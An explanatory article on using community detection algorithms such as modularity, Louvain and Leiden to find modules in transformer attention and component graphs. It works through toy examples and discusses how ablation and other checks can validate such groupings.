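# Community detection on transformer attention graphs: does it find functional modules, and how can such findings be validated?

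## What would count as a module in a transformer?

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. Community detection algorithms, which come from network science, sort the nodes of a graph into groups so that links are dense within groups and sparse between them. Researchers have recently applied these algorithms to graphs of a transformer's inner workings and called the resulting groups modules. In everyday use, a module is a part with a function, like a car's fuel pump, but community detection algorithms don't test whether a group has a function.

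### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these experiments use, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small has twelve), and each layer contains two kinds of component.

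Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a short vector, the query, and compares it with another short vector, the key, at that position and every earlier one. Better matches get higher scores, which the head rescales into positive weights that sum to one. It then gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result at the current position. The attention map is the table of all these weights for one head on one input. For a ten-token sentence, each map is ten by ten, and GPT-2 small produces 144 of them, one for each head.

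The other component is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of neurons and works on each position separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes a neuron as reading one direction and writing another. It measures how far the vector points along the first direction, passes that number through a nonlinear function, and adds a corresponding amount of the second.

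Heads and MLPs both add to the vector, and neither replaces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update for a layer roughly like this:

*new vector = old vector + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP*

The MLP takes its input after the attention heads have added their outputs to the vector. Since every component adds its output in this way, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they say that components "read from" it (multiply it by a learned matrix) and "write to" it (add their output).

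Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, researchers can estimate how much of the input to a head in layer 9 came from a particular head in layer 2. A transformer can therefore be viewed as a network of components that pass signals to each other. But every component can in principle receive signals from every component in every earlier layer, so researchers have to decide which connections are strong enough to include in the graph.

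### Induction, the standard test case

Several experiments on modules rely on a behaviour called induction, because researchers understand it better than almost anything else transformers do. For example, if the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction predicts "sat" as the next word because "sat" followed "cat" earlier.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers predict "sat" after the second "cat" in a text that already contains "cat sat". The earlier head attends to the previous token at every position, so at the first "sat" it copies information about "cat" into that position's vector. At the second "cat", the later head's query matches positions whose preceding word was "cat". The head therefore attends to "sat" and copies it forward, which raises the probability of "sat" as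 the next word. The term "induction head" refers only to the later head.

The two heads have to be in different layers. The vectors at "sat" and the second "cat" have nothing in common at the start, so a single layer would have nothing to match (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

The mechanism works for any pair of tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan. At the next "Michael", induction favours "Jordan" over "Jackson" or "Faraday", whatever the model learned about those names in training. The mechanism also works on nonsense, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely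 to come next. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores each head on the attention criterion from 0 to 1, averaged over 1,000 random sequences.

One can also score the whole model. Wang feeds it 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measures the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The "induction gain" is the average loss on the original tokens minus the average loss on the copy. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so a positive gain has to come from copying.

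Induction heads are a good but lenient test case, because researchers already know which heads to look for, and a method that finds them may find nothing else of interest.

### Graphs, and three claims about a group

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them, and a link can have a weight (its strength) and a direction. In a transformer, the nodes might be attention heads or MLP neurons. They might also be the tokens of a sentence, with one attention map supplying the link weights, but the groups then contain tokens and tell you about components only indirectly. A partition assigns each node to exactly one group. The groups are communities if their members link to one another more densely than expected by chance. The usual score for this is modularity, written Q, which is higher when the links are more concentrated inside the groups.

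Now suppose an algorithm has put eight heads in one community. Someone who calls them a module could be making any of these claims:

- **Structural:** the heads have dense links to one another. The evidence is the graph itself, for instance a graph of how well the output directions of one head line up with the directions that a later head reads.
- **Statistical:** the heads are active on the same inputs. The evidence is a record of activity over many texts.
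- **Causal:** the heads jointly carry out some computation. The evidence has to come from an intervention.

The basic intervention is ablation, in which an experimenter replaces a component's contribution to the residual stream with zero or its average value and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

Neuroscientists have long faced the same ambiguity. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) note that researchers usually identify functional modules in animal brains from either activity recordings or the effects of lesions. They regard lesions as possibly the most authoritative evidence, though they warn repeatedly that single lesions can mislead. Recordings are limited because correlated activity may reveal little about mechanism. Béna and Goodman illustrate this with two neuroscientists' example of a speedometer, which you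 can watch all day without learning much about what moves the car.

The structural and statistical claims are much easier to check than the third. The three sometimes hold together, but each can hold while the others fail, so checking the easier two is not enough to establish the third.

Parts of a network can be densely connected internally and still specialise only weakly. Béna and Goodman built small recurrent networks (not transformers) from two densely connected halves and varied the number of connections between them. Each half received an image of a handwritten digit. The halves needed to exchange only one bit to solve the task, whether the digit was odd or even, so each could have specialised in its own image. With two equal halves, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum. They measured specialisation by ablation,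 by correlations in activity, and by training a small extra network to read the digits out of each half, and all three showed the same pattern.

An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), found that a Q of 0.35 was compatible with little or no specialisation. By their formula, that Q corresponds to a network with about 18 percent of the possible connections between its halves. A high Q is therefore not enough to establish that communities are functionally specialised. But these are toy networks whose structure the experimenters imposed, so the result doesn't show that the communities in a trained transformer have no function.

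Attention heads can be active together without serving a function. For example, two heads in the same layer might both focus sharply whenever the text is inside quotation marks, because both read a "quotation" signal written by an earlier neuron. Their activity would correlate almost perfectly, but neither could feed the other, since heads in one layer run in parallel. If no later component read the directions they write to, deleting both heads would leave the output unchanged.

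Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, considers this possibility and also a second one, a group whose shared output the rest of the network has to compensate for, so that removing the group might even help. Xu found something like this in OLMoE, a language model that routes each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. After sorting the inputs by their routing, Xu found groupings of heads that matched known head types better than random splits of the data would predict, by about three standard deviations. Yet removing the most isolated group, 22 heads, lowered the model's average loss. We can't tell from one result on one model how common such groups are, but it does show that a solid correlation doesn't prove a group is a working unit.

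Neurons can serve the same function without being active together, and the clearest example comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that let Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They found many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and nudge the answer to fit, rather than a tidy procedure. One neuron fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, while others respond to other ranges and patterns. The model could still do the arithmetic when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5 percent, in each middle and late MLP layer and set the rest of those layers' neurons to their average activations.

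These neurons do arithmetic together, but clustering by activity might well separate them. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 would seldom fire on the same prompt as a neuron for a distant range, and the two don't need strong links to each other because each can contribute directly to the output. Nikankin and colleagues didn't run any clustering, so this is an inference from the firing patterns. It is limited by the fact that several of the neurons do fire together on any given sum.

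Even the two heads that perform induction may not count as a module by every criterion. They are strongly linked and together perform a known function, but they are not always active together. The earlier head copies from the previous token on any text, while the later one can find a match only when the text repeats itself. A researcher who grouped heads by when they are active could easily put the two in different communities.

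### Modules that are not sets of components

All of this assumes that any module is a set of whole heads or whole neurons, which might not be true. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply double dissociation, a strict causal standard from neuroscience that requires damage to one part to harm function A and spare B, and damage to another part to do the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to separate two tasks that have no computation in common. In one type of network, removing the neurons that seemed to specialise gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and the best reassignment of neurons they found reached only 0.08. When they instead looked for separate sets of directions in the space of activity, with each direction spread over many neurons, the score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions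 didn't have to be at right angles.

For pretrained language models, they report a similar split between syntax and semantics, based on which sentences are nearest neighbours within each set of directions. This is weaker evidence than removal, but the recurrent networks are enough to show that community detection can miss modules. It sorts nodes into groups, so if the nodes are neurons and the real modules are sets of directions spread across the same neurons, no partition of the graph will recover them. Failing to find modules this way is therefore not good evidence that there are none.

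Modularity is also a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a system as having some functional specialisation if a function consistently uses only part of it, and as modular if that specialisation is very pronounced. Below, "functional module" means a group of components that an intervention has shown to carry out an identifiable computation together. A group identified only from the links between its components is called a "structural community".

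### What clustering would buy

Researchers normally begin with a behaviour. They write a set of prompts that call for it, then search for the smallest set of components that reproduces it, called a circuit. Barez and colleagues describe much of the field this way and say that the approach scales poorly to large models and complex behaviours. Researchers also find only the mechanisms they thought to look for, which is a drawback for anyone worried about safety.

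If the communities in a graph were real functional modules, clustering would let a researcher divide up a model first and then work out what each part does, without choosing a behaviour in advance. Building the graph can also take very little compute. Wang computes every potential connection in GPT-2 small from its weights in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Testing every possible group of heads would be impractical by comparison, since 144 heads can form about 481 million different groups of five.

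One view is that clustering reveals functional organisation. Training shapes which components can pass information to which, so groups in the graph should reflect a division of labour. Wang's study is the most direct attempt to show this. He reports that the known induction heads fall into one community, even though the method was not told to look for them. Xu disagrees, and treats a cluster as only a proposed module until ablation confirms it.

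The two are closer than they sound, since Wang also tests a community by ablation and Xu finds several clusters that pass. They disagree about how much an untested cluster is worth. Wang ablated only the community whose function he already knew, which leaves open the case that matters most in practice, a community that no one can explain. If most of those had an identifiable function, clustering would be a way to discover how a model is organised. Even if few did, it would still be useful for narrowing 481 million candidates to a shortlist.

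## How does community detection choose its groups?

To narrow 481 million candidates to a shortlist, an algorithm needs a way to rank them. Most community detection algorithms score partitions of the graph and search for the one with the best score. The choice of score determines what counts as a group, so different scores can produce different groups from the same graph. The most popular score by far is modularity.

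### Modularity, term by term

Suppose a graph has six nodes, A to F. A, B and C all link to one another, and so do D, E and F. One more link runs from C to D, which makes seven links in total. Most people would split this graph into its two triangles.

In that split, six of the seven links fall inside the groups. Putting all six nodes in one group would raise the count to seven, but that partition would be uninformative. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, therefore score a partition by the share of links inside its groups minus the share expected there by chance.

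Their null model, the randomised graph that defines "by chance", keeps each node's number of links (its degree) but shuffles where the links go. Cutting every link in half and reconnecting the halves at random produces such a graph. If the graph has W links, there are 2W half-links, kᵢ of them at node i. Each half-link at i has a chance of about kⱼ/2W of meeting one at j, so the expected number of links between i and j is kᵢkⱼ/2W.

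In the example W is 7. A and B have degree 2, so chance predicts 2 × 2 / 14 = 0.29 links between them, and there is actually one. C and D have degree 3, so chance predicts 3 × 3 / 14 = 0.64. Modularity adds up the differences between actual and expected links:

*Q = (1/2W) × Σ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W)*

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have a link and 0 if they don't. The sum covers every pair of nodes in the same group, in both orders, so it counts each link twice. Dividing by 2W turns the result into a share of all links. The sum also pairs each node with itself, because random reconnection can join two half-links of the same node.

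For a calculation by hand, an equivalent version with one term per group is easier:

*Q = sum over groups of [links inside / W − (total degree / 2W)²]*

Each triangle has three links inside and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Splitting the graph into the two triangles gives Q = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.357. Putting every node in a single group gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. If every node is its own group, there are no internal links and Q is −0.17. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically score about 0.3 to 0.7, though graphs without real groups can score that high too.

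C and D are more strongly linked than chance predicts, but maximizing modularity still puts them in different groups because merging the two triangles would group nine more pairs of nodes. Chance predicts 3.5 links among those pairs, and there is only one.

The same formula works when links have different strengths, as they do in most graphs of transformers. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, treats a link of weight 3 as three parallel links, so a node's degree becomes the total weight of its links and W becomes the total weight in the graph. He warns that the weights have to measure closeness or similarity. Air traffic can fail to do this, since it is very heavy between Los Angeles and Tokyo, which are neither near each other nor alike. The links don't have to be physical connections. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, applied Q to graphs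 in which a link measures how similarly two units of a network behave.

The null model is also a choice. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, say that it should depend on what constrains the links. In a transformer, heads in the same layer can't feed each other. The standard null model still expects links between them, so a pair of heads from one layer lowers the score of any group that contains both. They can still end up together if they share strong links to heads in other layers.

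### Searching for the best partition

Six nodes allow 203 partitions, so a computer can score them all. The number of partitions grows too fast to do this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and no known algorithm always finds the highest Q in reasonable time. Researchers therefore use approximate searches, most often the Louvain algorithm. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced this algorithm, which repeats two phases.

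In the first phase, every node starts as its own group. The algorithm visits the nodes one by one and moves each to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most, or leaves it alone if no move helps. This is quick to compute, because adding a lone node i to a group changes Q by

*(links from i to the group) / W − kᵢ × (total degree of the group) / 2W²*

On the two triangles, visiting the nodes in alphabetical order, the search goes like this:

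1. A could join B, for a gain of 0.102, or C, for 0.082. It joins B, because C has more links and a link to C is less surprising.
2. B stays with A. C joins them, for a gain of 0.163.
3. D would lower Q by joining A, B and C. It gains 0.082 from either E or F, and a tie-break puts it with E.
4. E now does better with F (0.102) than with D (0.082), so it leaves D on its own. F stays with E.
5. On the second round D joins E and F, for a gain of 0.163. A third round changes nothing.

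Q has now risen from −0.17 to 0.357. The second phase shrinks each group to a single node, with a link to itself that carries the group's internal weight, and replaces the links between each pair of groups with one link of the same total weight. The algorithm then runs the first phase again on this smaller graph. Here only two nodes remain, and merging them would lower Q to 0, so the search ends. On a larger graph the phases alternate until Q stops rising, and the successive partitions form a hierarchy of small groups within larger ones.

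Louvain is fast; Blondel and colleagues ran it on a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes. They also ran it on a network of phone calls among 2.6 million Belgian customers and compared the communities with the customers' languages, which were not in the graph. In all but one of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, over 85 percent of members spoke the same language. So communities can match real divisions, at least in a network where people mostly call others who speak their language.

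### What Leiden repairs

Louvain can return a community made of parts that have no links between them. Suppose one node is the only bridge between two halves of a community. Later in the search, the bridge's other neighbours form a group elsewhere, and the bridge moves there because that raises Q, which leaves the two halves unconnected. Splitting the halves would now raise Q, but Louvain moves one node at a time, and a node that left alone would lose its links to its own half, so they all stay. The second phase then shrinks the whole community to one node, and after that Louvain cannot separate the halves.

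Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, measured how often Louvain produces badly connected communities in six networks with between 317,000 and 39 million nodes. They counted a community as badly connected if their algorithm, run on that community alone, could raise Q by splitting it. After one run of Louvain, 23 percent of communities were badly connected in a network from Amazon, 16 percent in one from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and 14 percent in a network of UK web pages. Usually only about 1 percent were fully disconnected.

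Restarting Louvain from its own result raised the share of disconnected communities to 16 percent in the DBLP network and the share of badly connected ones to 25 percent in the Amazon network. Q kept rising during these restarts, so a researcher who tracked only Q would have seen steady improvement.

The Leiden algorithm, proposed as a replacement for Louvain, adds a step between Louvain's two phases. Once nodes stop changing communities, it splits each community into single nodes, then merges nodes within that community only where the links between them are strong enough. A community with two weakly linked halves usually ends up as two pieces. The algorithm then shrinks each piece, rather than the whole community, to one node. The pieces start out in the same community, but later moves can separate them.

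Traag and colleagues prove that every community Leiden returns is connected, though some can still be badly connected after one run. In their tests, Leiden did worse than Louvain on this measure in the first run but better from the second onwards, and with enough repetition the badly connected communities disappear. The two methods' scores barely differ. For example, the best Q for DBLP was 0.826 with Louvain and 0.839 with Leiden.

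These networks are sparse and far larger than any graph of attention heads, so the percentages may not apply to head graphs. If a head graph keeps every possible link between layers, a community can be fully disconnected only if all its heads are in one layer. But a community can easily contain two halves joined only by weak links, which matters if someone then looks for the community's function. Traag and colleagues make the same point about networks in biology and neuroscience, where researchers often assume that the members of a community do similar things.

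### How large should a group be?

Modularity has no setting for group size, but most software offers one. In *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, Reichardt and Bornholdt multiply the expected number of links by a resolution parameter, γ, which equals 1 in ordinary modularity. With a higher γ, nodes need more links between them to count as a group, so the groups get smaller.

The two triangles now score 6/7 − γ/2, and the single group scores 1 − γ. The single group is the best partition below γ = 0.29, and the two triangles are the best between 0.29 and 2.33. Above 2.33, C and D each split off into their own group, and above 3.5 every node is alone.

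*The stability of a graph partition* (2013) gives a more intuitive reading of γ, based on a walker who follows links at random. A group is good if the walker tends to stay in it, and γ is close to one divided by the length of the walk. A smaller γ therefore means a longer walk, which gives the walker more time to leave small groups, so it tends to stay only in large ones.

Neither reading shows which value of γ to use. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, say that no known principle identifies the right value, and that if a graph has groups of very different sizes, one value may not find them all. A common workaround is to try many values and trust partitions that survive small changes. The two triangles survive an eightfold change. But *Community detection in networks* (2016), a review of the field, warns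 that scanning across values can still miss groups of the relevant size. If a study of a transformer reports the number of communities at one value of γ, that number depends partly on the researcher's choice of γ.

### Other definitions of a group

**Normalised cut** divides the weight of the links leaving each group by that group's total degree, then adds up the results. Lower values are better. The two triangles get 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29, while splitting off A and B from the rest gives 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.70. Putting all the nodes in a single group always gives 0, so the researcher has to fix the number of groups in advance. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early study that later papers by the same team have replaced, used four groups. It found similar results with seven and ten groups but different ones with two.

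Finding the lowest normalised cut is also too slow for large graphs, so researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. This method first gives each node a number instead of a group label, chosen so that nodes with strong links get similar numbers. The numbers come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links and degrees (an eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing). In the example graph, the first eigenvector gives every node the same number, so it can't separate them. The second gives 1 to A and B, 0.59 to C, −0.59 to D, and −1 to E and F. Positive and negative numbers separate the two triangles, and C and D are the borderline cases because their numbers are closer to zero. With more groups, each node gets several numbers, and the k-means algorithm groups nodes whose numbers are close.

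**Infomap** scores a partition by how briefly you can describe a random walk on the graph. Without groups, every node needs a unique name. Grouping the nodes lets you reuse short names in different groups, much as different cities reuse street names (a comparison from the literature that Blondel and colleagues review), but you also have to record each move between groups. Groups therefore shorten the description only if the walker rarely leaves them. On the two triangles, the walker crosses between C and D once every seven steps on average. The description takes 2.32 bits per step with the triangles as groups and 2.56 bits without, so Infomap chooses the triangles. In a transformer, signals only travel from earlier layers to later ones, so a walk that followed the direction of the links would soon get stuck at the last layer. The researcher has to ignore the direction or keep restarting the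 walk.

The **stochastic block model** generates random graphs in which each node belongs to a group and the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. Fitting the model means looking for the groups and link probabilities that make the actual graph most probable. With the two triangles as groups, the link probabilities are 1 within groups, because all six possible links exist, and 1/9 between them, because one of nine does. The model then produces exactly this graph with a probability of 0.043. With a single group and a probability of 7/15 for every link, that falls to about 0.00003. More groups never make the fit worse, and six groups of one node each fit any graph on these six nodes perfectly, so the researcher has to fix the number of groups or penalise extra ones. The plain model also tends to group nodes by how many links they have (their degree), which a common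 variant corrects for.

All four methods pick out the triangles, but they can disagree about groups whose members are not densely linked to one another. Suppose three early heads each send a strong signal to the same three late heads, and there are no other links. Several previous-token heads feeding the same induction heads might look like this. Heads within each set of three have the same role but no links to one another. The table shows how each method rates a split by role.

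| Method | Early heads and late heads as two groups | All six heads in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (higher is better) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Normalised cut (lower is better) | 2, the worst possible value for two groups | 0, as for any graph |
| Infomap, bits per step (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.58 |
| Stochastic block model, probability of the graph (higher is better) | 1 | 0.00004 |

Only the stochastic block model finds the two roles. Its table of link probabilities can assign 0 to links within a group and 1 to links between the groups as easily as the reverse. The other three methods favor links within groups, so they keep the early and late heads together. *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* derives a method for detecting groups that link mainly to each other rather than internally, using the same differences between actual and expected links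 as modularity, but maximizing Q will not find groups of this kind.

The better grouping depends on what you want to know. If a module is a set of heads that pass signals to one another to do a job, all six belong together and modularity is the right method. Finding which heads are interchangeable requires the block model. Most work on transformers uses the first definition.

### Measuring whether two partitions agree

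Since the methods, the settings and even the order in which Louvain visits the nodes can change the result, researchers need a way to compare partitions. They can't just compare labels, because "group 1" in one run may be "group 2" in the next. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, looks at pairs of nodes instead. It counts the pairs that are together in both partitions and corrects the count for chance:

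*ARI = (actual count − expected count) / (maximum count − expected count)*

The expected count is the average count when nodes are assigned at random while keeping the group sizes in both partitions. The maximum count is the number of pairs that each partition groups together, averaged over the two partitions. Identical partitions score 1, random assignments score 0 on average, and partitions that agree less than expected by chance score below 0.

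Moving C into the other triangle's group gives a second partition, {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Of the 15 pairs of nodes, the original partition puts 6 together and the new one puts 7 together. Four pairs are together in both: A with B, and the three pairs among D, E and F. The expected count is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 and the maximum is (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5, so the ARI between the two partitions is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

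Correcting for chance lowers the score considerably. The two partitions agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67 percent, if you also count pairs that both keep apart, but their ARI is only 0.32. When groups are small, any partition keeps most pairs apart, so raw agreement is often high by chance. ARI also depends on the size of the graph. With 144 heads in two equal groups, moving one head to the other group still leaves an ARI of 0.97.

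Researchers can use the ARI to compare two runs of one algorithm, two different algorithms, or a partition with a list of known head types. A high ARI between two runs means the result is repeatable, but it would be just as high if both runs had only grouped the heads by layer.

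## How is a transformer turned into a graph?

Community detection methods all take a graph as input, but a transformer doesn't come with one, so researchers have to choose what the nodes are and what counts as a link between them.

The choice of nodes determines what a community can be. If the nodes are pieces of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, a community is a group of those pieces. It shows how the model relates the parts of that one input, and the next input will produce different groups. If the nodes are attention heads or neurons, a community is a group of parts of the model, and only this kind of community could be a functional module. "Attention graph" can mean either kind of graph, so it's easy to mistake a result about the input for a result about the model.

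### Graphs of tokens

An attention map is almost a graph already, because its weights can serve as link strengths, but a researcher still has to make some decisions.

Averaging the attention maps of all the heads gives a single graph, but it mixes heads that do different things. If one head attends to the previous token and another to an earlier copy of the current token, the average of the two contains both sets of links at half strength and matches neither head's pattern.

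The links also have a direction. In a language model, "sat" can draw on an earlier "cat" but not the other way round. Many community detection algorithms are designed for undirected links, so researchers often make the map symmetric by averaging each entry with the entry for the same two tokens in the opposite direction. This removes the information about which token drew on which.

Attention weights are never exactly zero, so every permitted link exists. Researchers often delete all links below some threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the result a lot.

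Anttila Ryderup and Hsu (2024), in their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis *On the Role of Attention Maps in Visual Transformers*, built graphs like this from photographs of flowers. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Their model had one attention layer with one head, so they didn't need to average attention across heads or layers. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, has 196 patches, and each can attend to all the others.

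For each photograph, they deleted the links below a threshold, ran a community detection algorithm and computed modularity, then repeated this for many thresholds. They looked for a range of thresholds over which the number of communities stayed constant, judging by eye where it began and ended, and chose the threshold in that range with the highest modularity.

One paper compared three algorithms on a photograph of tulips. Louvain reached a modularity (Q) of 0.612 (the paper's discussion gives 0.527 for the same image), Infomap reached 0.505, and a method that first converts the graph into points in space reached 0.357. The paper concluded that Louvain worked best. But Louvain searches for partitions with a high Q and Infomap doesn't, so comparing them by Q favors Louvain. Each algorithm also had its own threshold, so they weren't partitioning the same graph.

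The communities looked sensible in the better cases. Louvain divided a sunflower into its petals, its central disk and the background. It divided the tulips into one community of petals, one of petals with some background, and two of background. According to the thesis, Louvain didn't cluster the patches effectively on one of the two rose photographs.

### Does a high score mean that the groups are meaningful?

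Anttila Ryderup and Hsu also ran Louvain on an image of random pixels, which has no natural groups. The table lists all five images. The last column follows from the attention weights of each patch summing to one, which means a patch can have at most 24 outgoing links with a weight of 0.041 or more.

| Image | Threshold | Communities | Q | Most outgoing links a patch can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
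| Tulips | 0.041 | 4 | 0.612 | 24 |
| Sunflower | 0.026 | 3 | 0.539 | 38 |
| Rose 1 | 0.015 | 4 | 0.380 | about 65 |
| Rose 2 | 0.010 | 3 | 0.337 | 100 |
| Random pixels | 0.005 | 3 | 0.035 | all of them |

The random image scored far lower than the flowers, which Anttila Ryderup and Hsu take as a sign that the flower communities are real. But Q rises with the threshold in every row of the table. This may be because the model's attention is more concentrated for images with clearer structure, which would allow a higher threshold, or because deleting links raises Q by itself. We can't tell which from the table, because no two images share a threshold. A fairer comparison uses the highest Q that the random image reached at any threshold, which was 0.175. That is still about half the score of the lowest-scoring flower, so I think it is modest evidence that real photographs produce more clustering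 than noise.

It is weaker evidence that the groups reflect meaning. In a single-layer model, the queries and keys come almost directly from each patch's pixels and position in the image. Yellow petals, a brown disk and a green background differ in colour and location, so an algorithm that used only those two features might well find the same three groups. The thesis doesn't compare its communities with the output of such an algorithm. Computing the adjusted Rand index between the communities and hand-drawn petal outlines would also measure directly how well the communities match a meaningful part of the image.

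An even simpler case of high Q with meaningless groups is a language model head that always attends to the previous token. For a text of 100 tokens, its graph is a chain with 99 links. Dividing the chain into ten segments of ten tokens cuts only nine links and gives a Q of 0.81. The segments would be the same for any 100-token text, even random words.

Anttila Ryderup and Hsu went beyond Q with an intervention, setting the attention layer's output to zero for every patch in chosen communities and recording the model's scores for each kind of flower. For the tulips, the model's original scores convert to a 92 percent probability for "tulips". This rose to 96 percent without the two background communities and fell to 62 percent without the main petal community. Without both communities that contained petals, it fell to 10 percent, and the model chose "sunflower" instead.

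The model had classified the first rose as a dandelion. Zeroing three of its four communities made "rose" the top answer, but with a probability of only 28 percent, compared with the 20 percent that random guessing among five flowers would give.

These results show that the model uses the petals to recognise tulips. The thesis has no control in which the researchers zeroed an equal number of patches chosen some other way, so the results don't show that the communities are special. The thesis also covers only four photographs, which its authors attribute to the work of setting each threshold by hand. They add that attention maps in language models may have a very different structure.

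### Sinks, hubs and influence

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most other tokens, whatever the text is about. In language models, it is usually the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful, so many heads learn to put the weight on the sink.

In a graph, a sink becomes a hub with strong links to almost every other node, which can hide real groups. Suppose a text has a first token and two groups of 20 tokens. Ignoring word order, each token in a group gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token and spreads the other 20 percent evenly over its own group. Without the first token, splitting the graph into the two groups gives a Q of 0.5, the highest possible for two groups, but with it, no partition that keeps both groups whole and separate scores above 0.02.

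Thresholding makes this worse because the links within a group weigh only about 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 would delete all of them and leave just the links to the first token. Removing the sink before building the graph avoids the problem, but the communities then depend on another choice by the researcher.

The weight on a link can also be a poor guide to its influence. What a head adds at each position is a weighted sum of vectors:

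*output at position i = Σ (attention from i to j) × (vector computed from position j)*

A token with a large attention weight contributes little if its vector is short. For example, if the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.08. Another token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.6, over seven times as long. Even a long vector has no effect on the model's answer if no later component uses the direction it points in.

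*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) argued that in older, recurrent text classifiers, one could often change the attention weights substantially and get nearly the same prediction. Critics replied that the model's actual weights could still be informative even if other weights gave the same answer. Both points seem right to me. The weights in a token graph therefore describe where a head attends, but not how much that attention matters to the output.

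Deeper models have a further problem. By layer 9, the vector at "mat" contains information that earlier heads gathered from other words, so a head that attends to that position may pick up information from elsewhere in the sentence.

### Graphs of components, from the weights

A graph of heads or neurons needs a different kind of link. Wang uses the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 to test whether one head uses another head's output. He extends the score to neurons, to the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and to the matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions.

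Suppose an earlier head takes in a vector u and adds Wu to the residual stream, where W is a matrix of learned weights. A later head multiplies the contents of the stream by its own matrix, R. The stream is a sum, so the part of the result that comes directly from the earlier head is RWu. The earlier head can therefore affect the later one directly if RW is large, but not if RW is zero, whatever the text.

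The size of a matrix, written ‖RW‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This would be large for any two heads with large weights, so the score divides by the sizes of both matrices:

*C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)*

C lies between 0 and 1. Wang proves that its square is a weighted average:

*C² = Σ (share of reading in direction k) × (share of writing in direction l) × cos²(angle between k and l)*

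Suppose the stream has four dimensions. The earlier head puts 90 percent of its squared weight into writing along the first axis and 10 percent along the second. The later head puts half of its squared weight into reading from the first axis and half into reading from the third. They overlap only on the first axis, so C² is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

To judge whether 0.45 is high, we need the value for two unrelated heads. The squared cosines between a random direction and the d axes of the space always sum to 1. No axis is special, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and the same holds for any other fixed direction. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so its expected value is also 1/d, however the heads divide their weight among directions. The expected value of C² is 0.25 in the example and 0.0013 in GPT-2 small, where d is 768. The value for GPT-2 small corresponds to a C of about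 0.036.

Scores for heads are therefore small even when the match is good. A head in GPT-2 small can write in at most 64 directions. If one head writes evenly over 64 directions and another reads evenly over the same 64, C is only 0.125. It reaches 1 only when both heads use the same single direction. So C measures how narrow and well matched a channel is, which isn't quite the same as how much information could pass through it.

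Each pair of heads has three such scores, because the later head uses the stream to form queries, to form keys, and to decide what to copy. In induction, for example, the previous-token head mainly affects the later head's keys.

The same weights give different graphs depending on how strict the rule is for turning scores into links. Before training, nearly all pairs score close to chance. After training, 47 percent of the scores in GPT-2 small are significantly above chance, so linking all of those pairs would make a very dense graph. Wang instead compares each score with other scores of the same type between layers equally far apart, and keeps the exceptional ones. This leaves 1,051 links out of 28,512 candidates.

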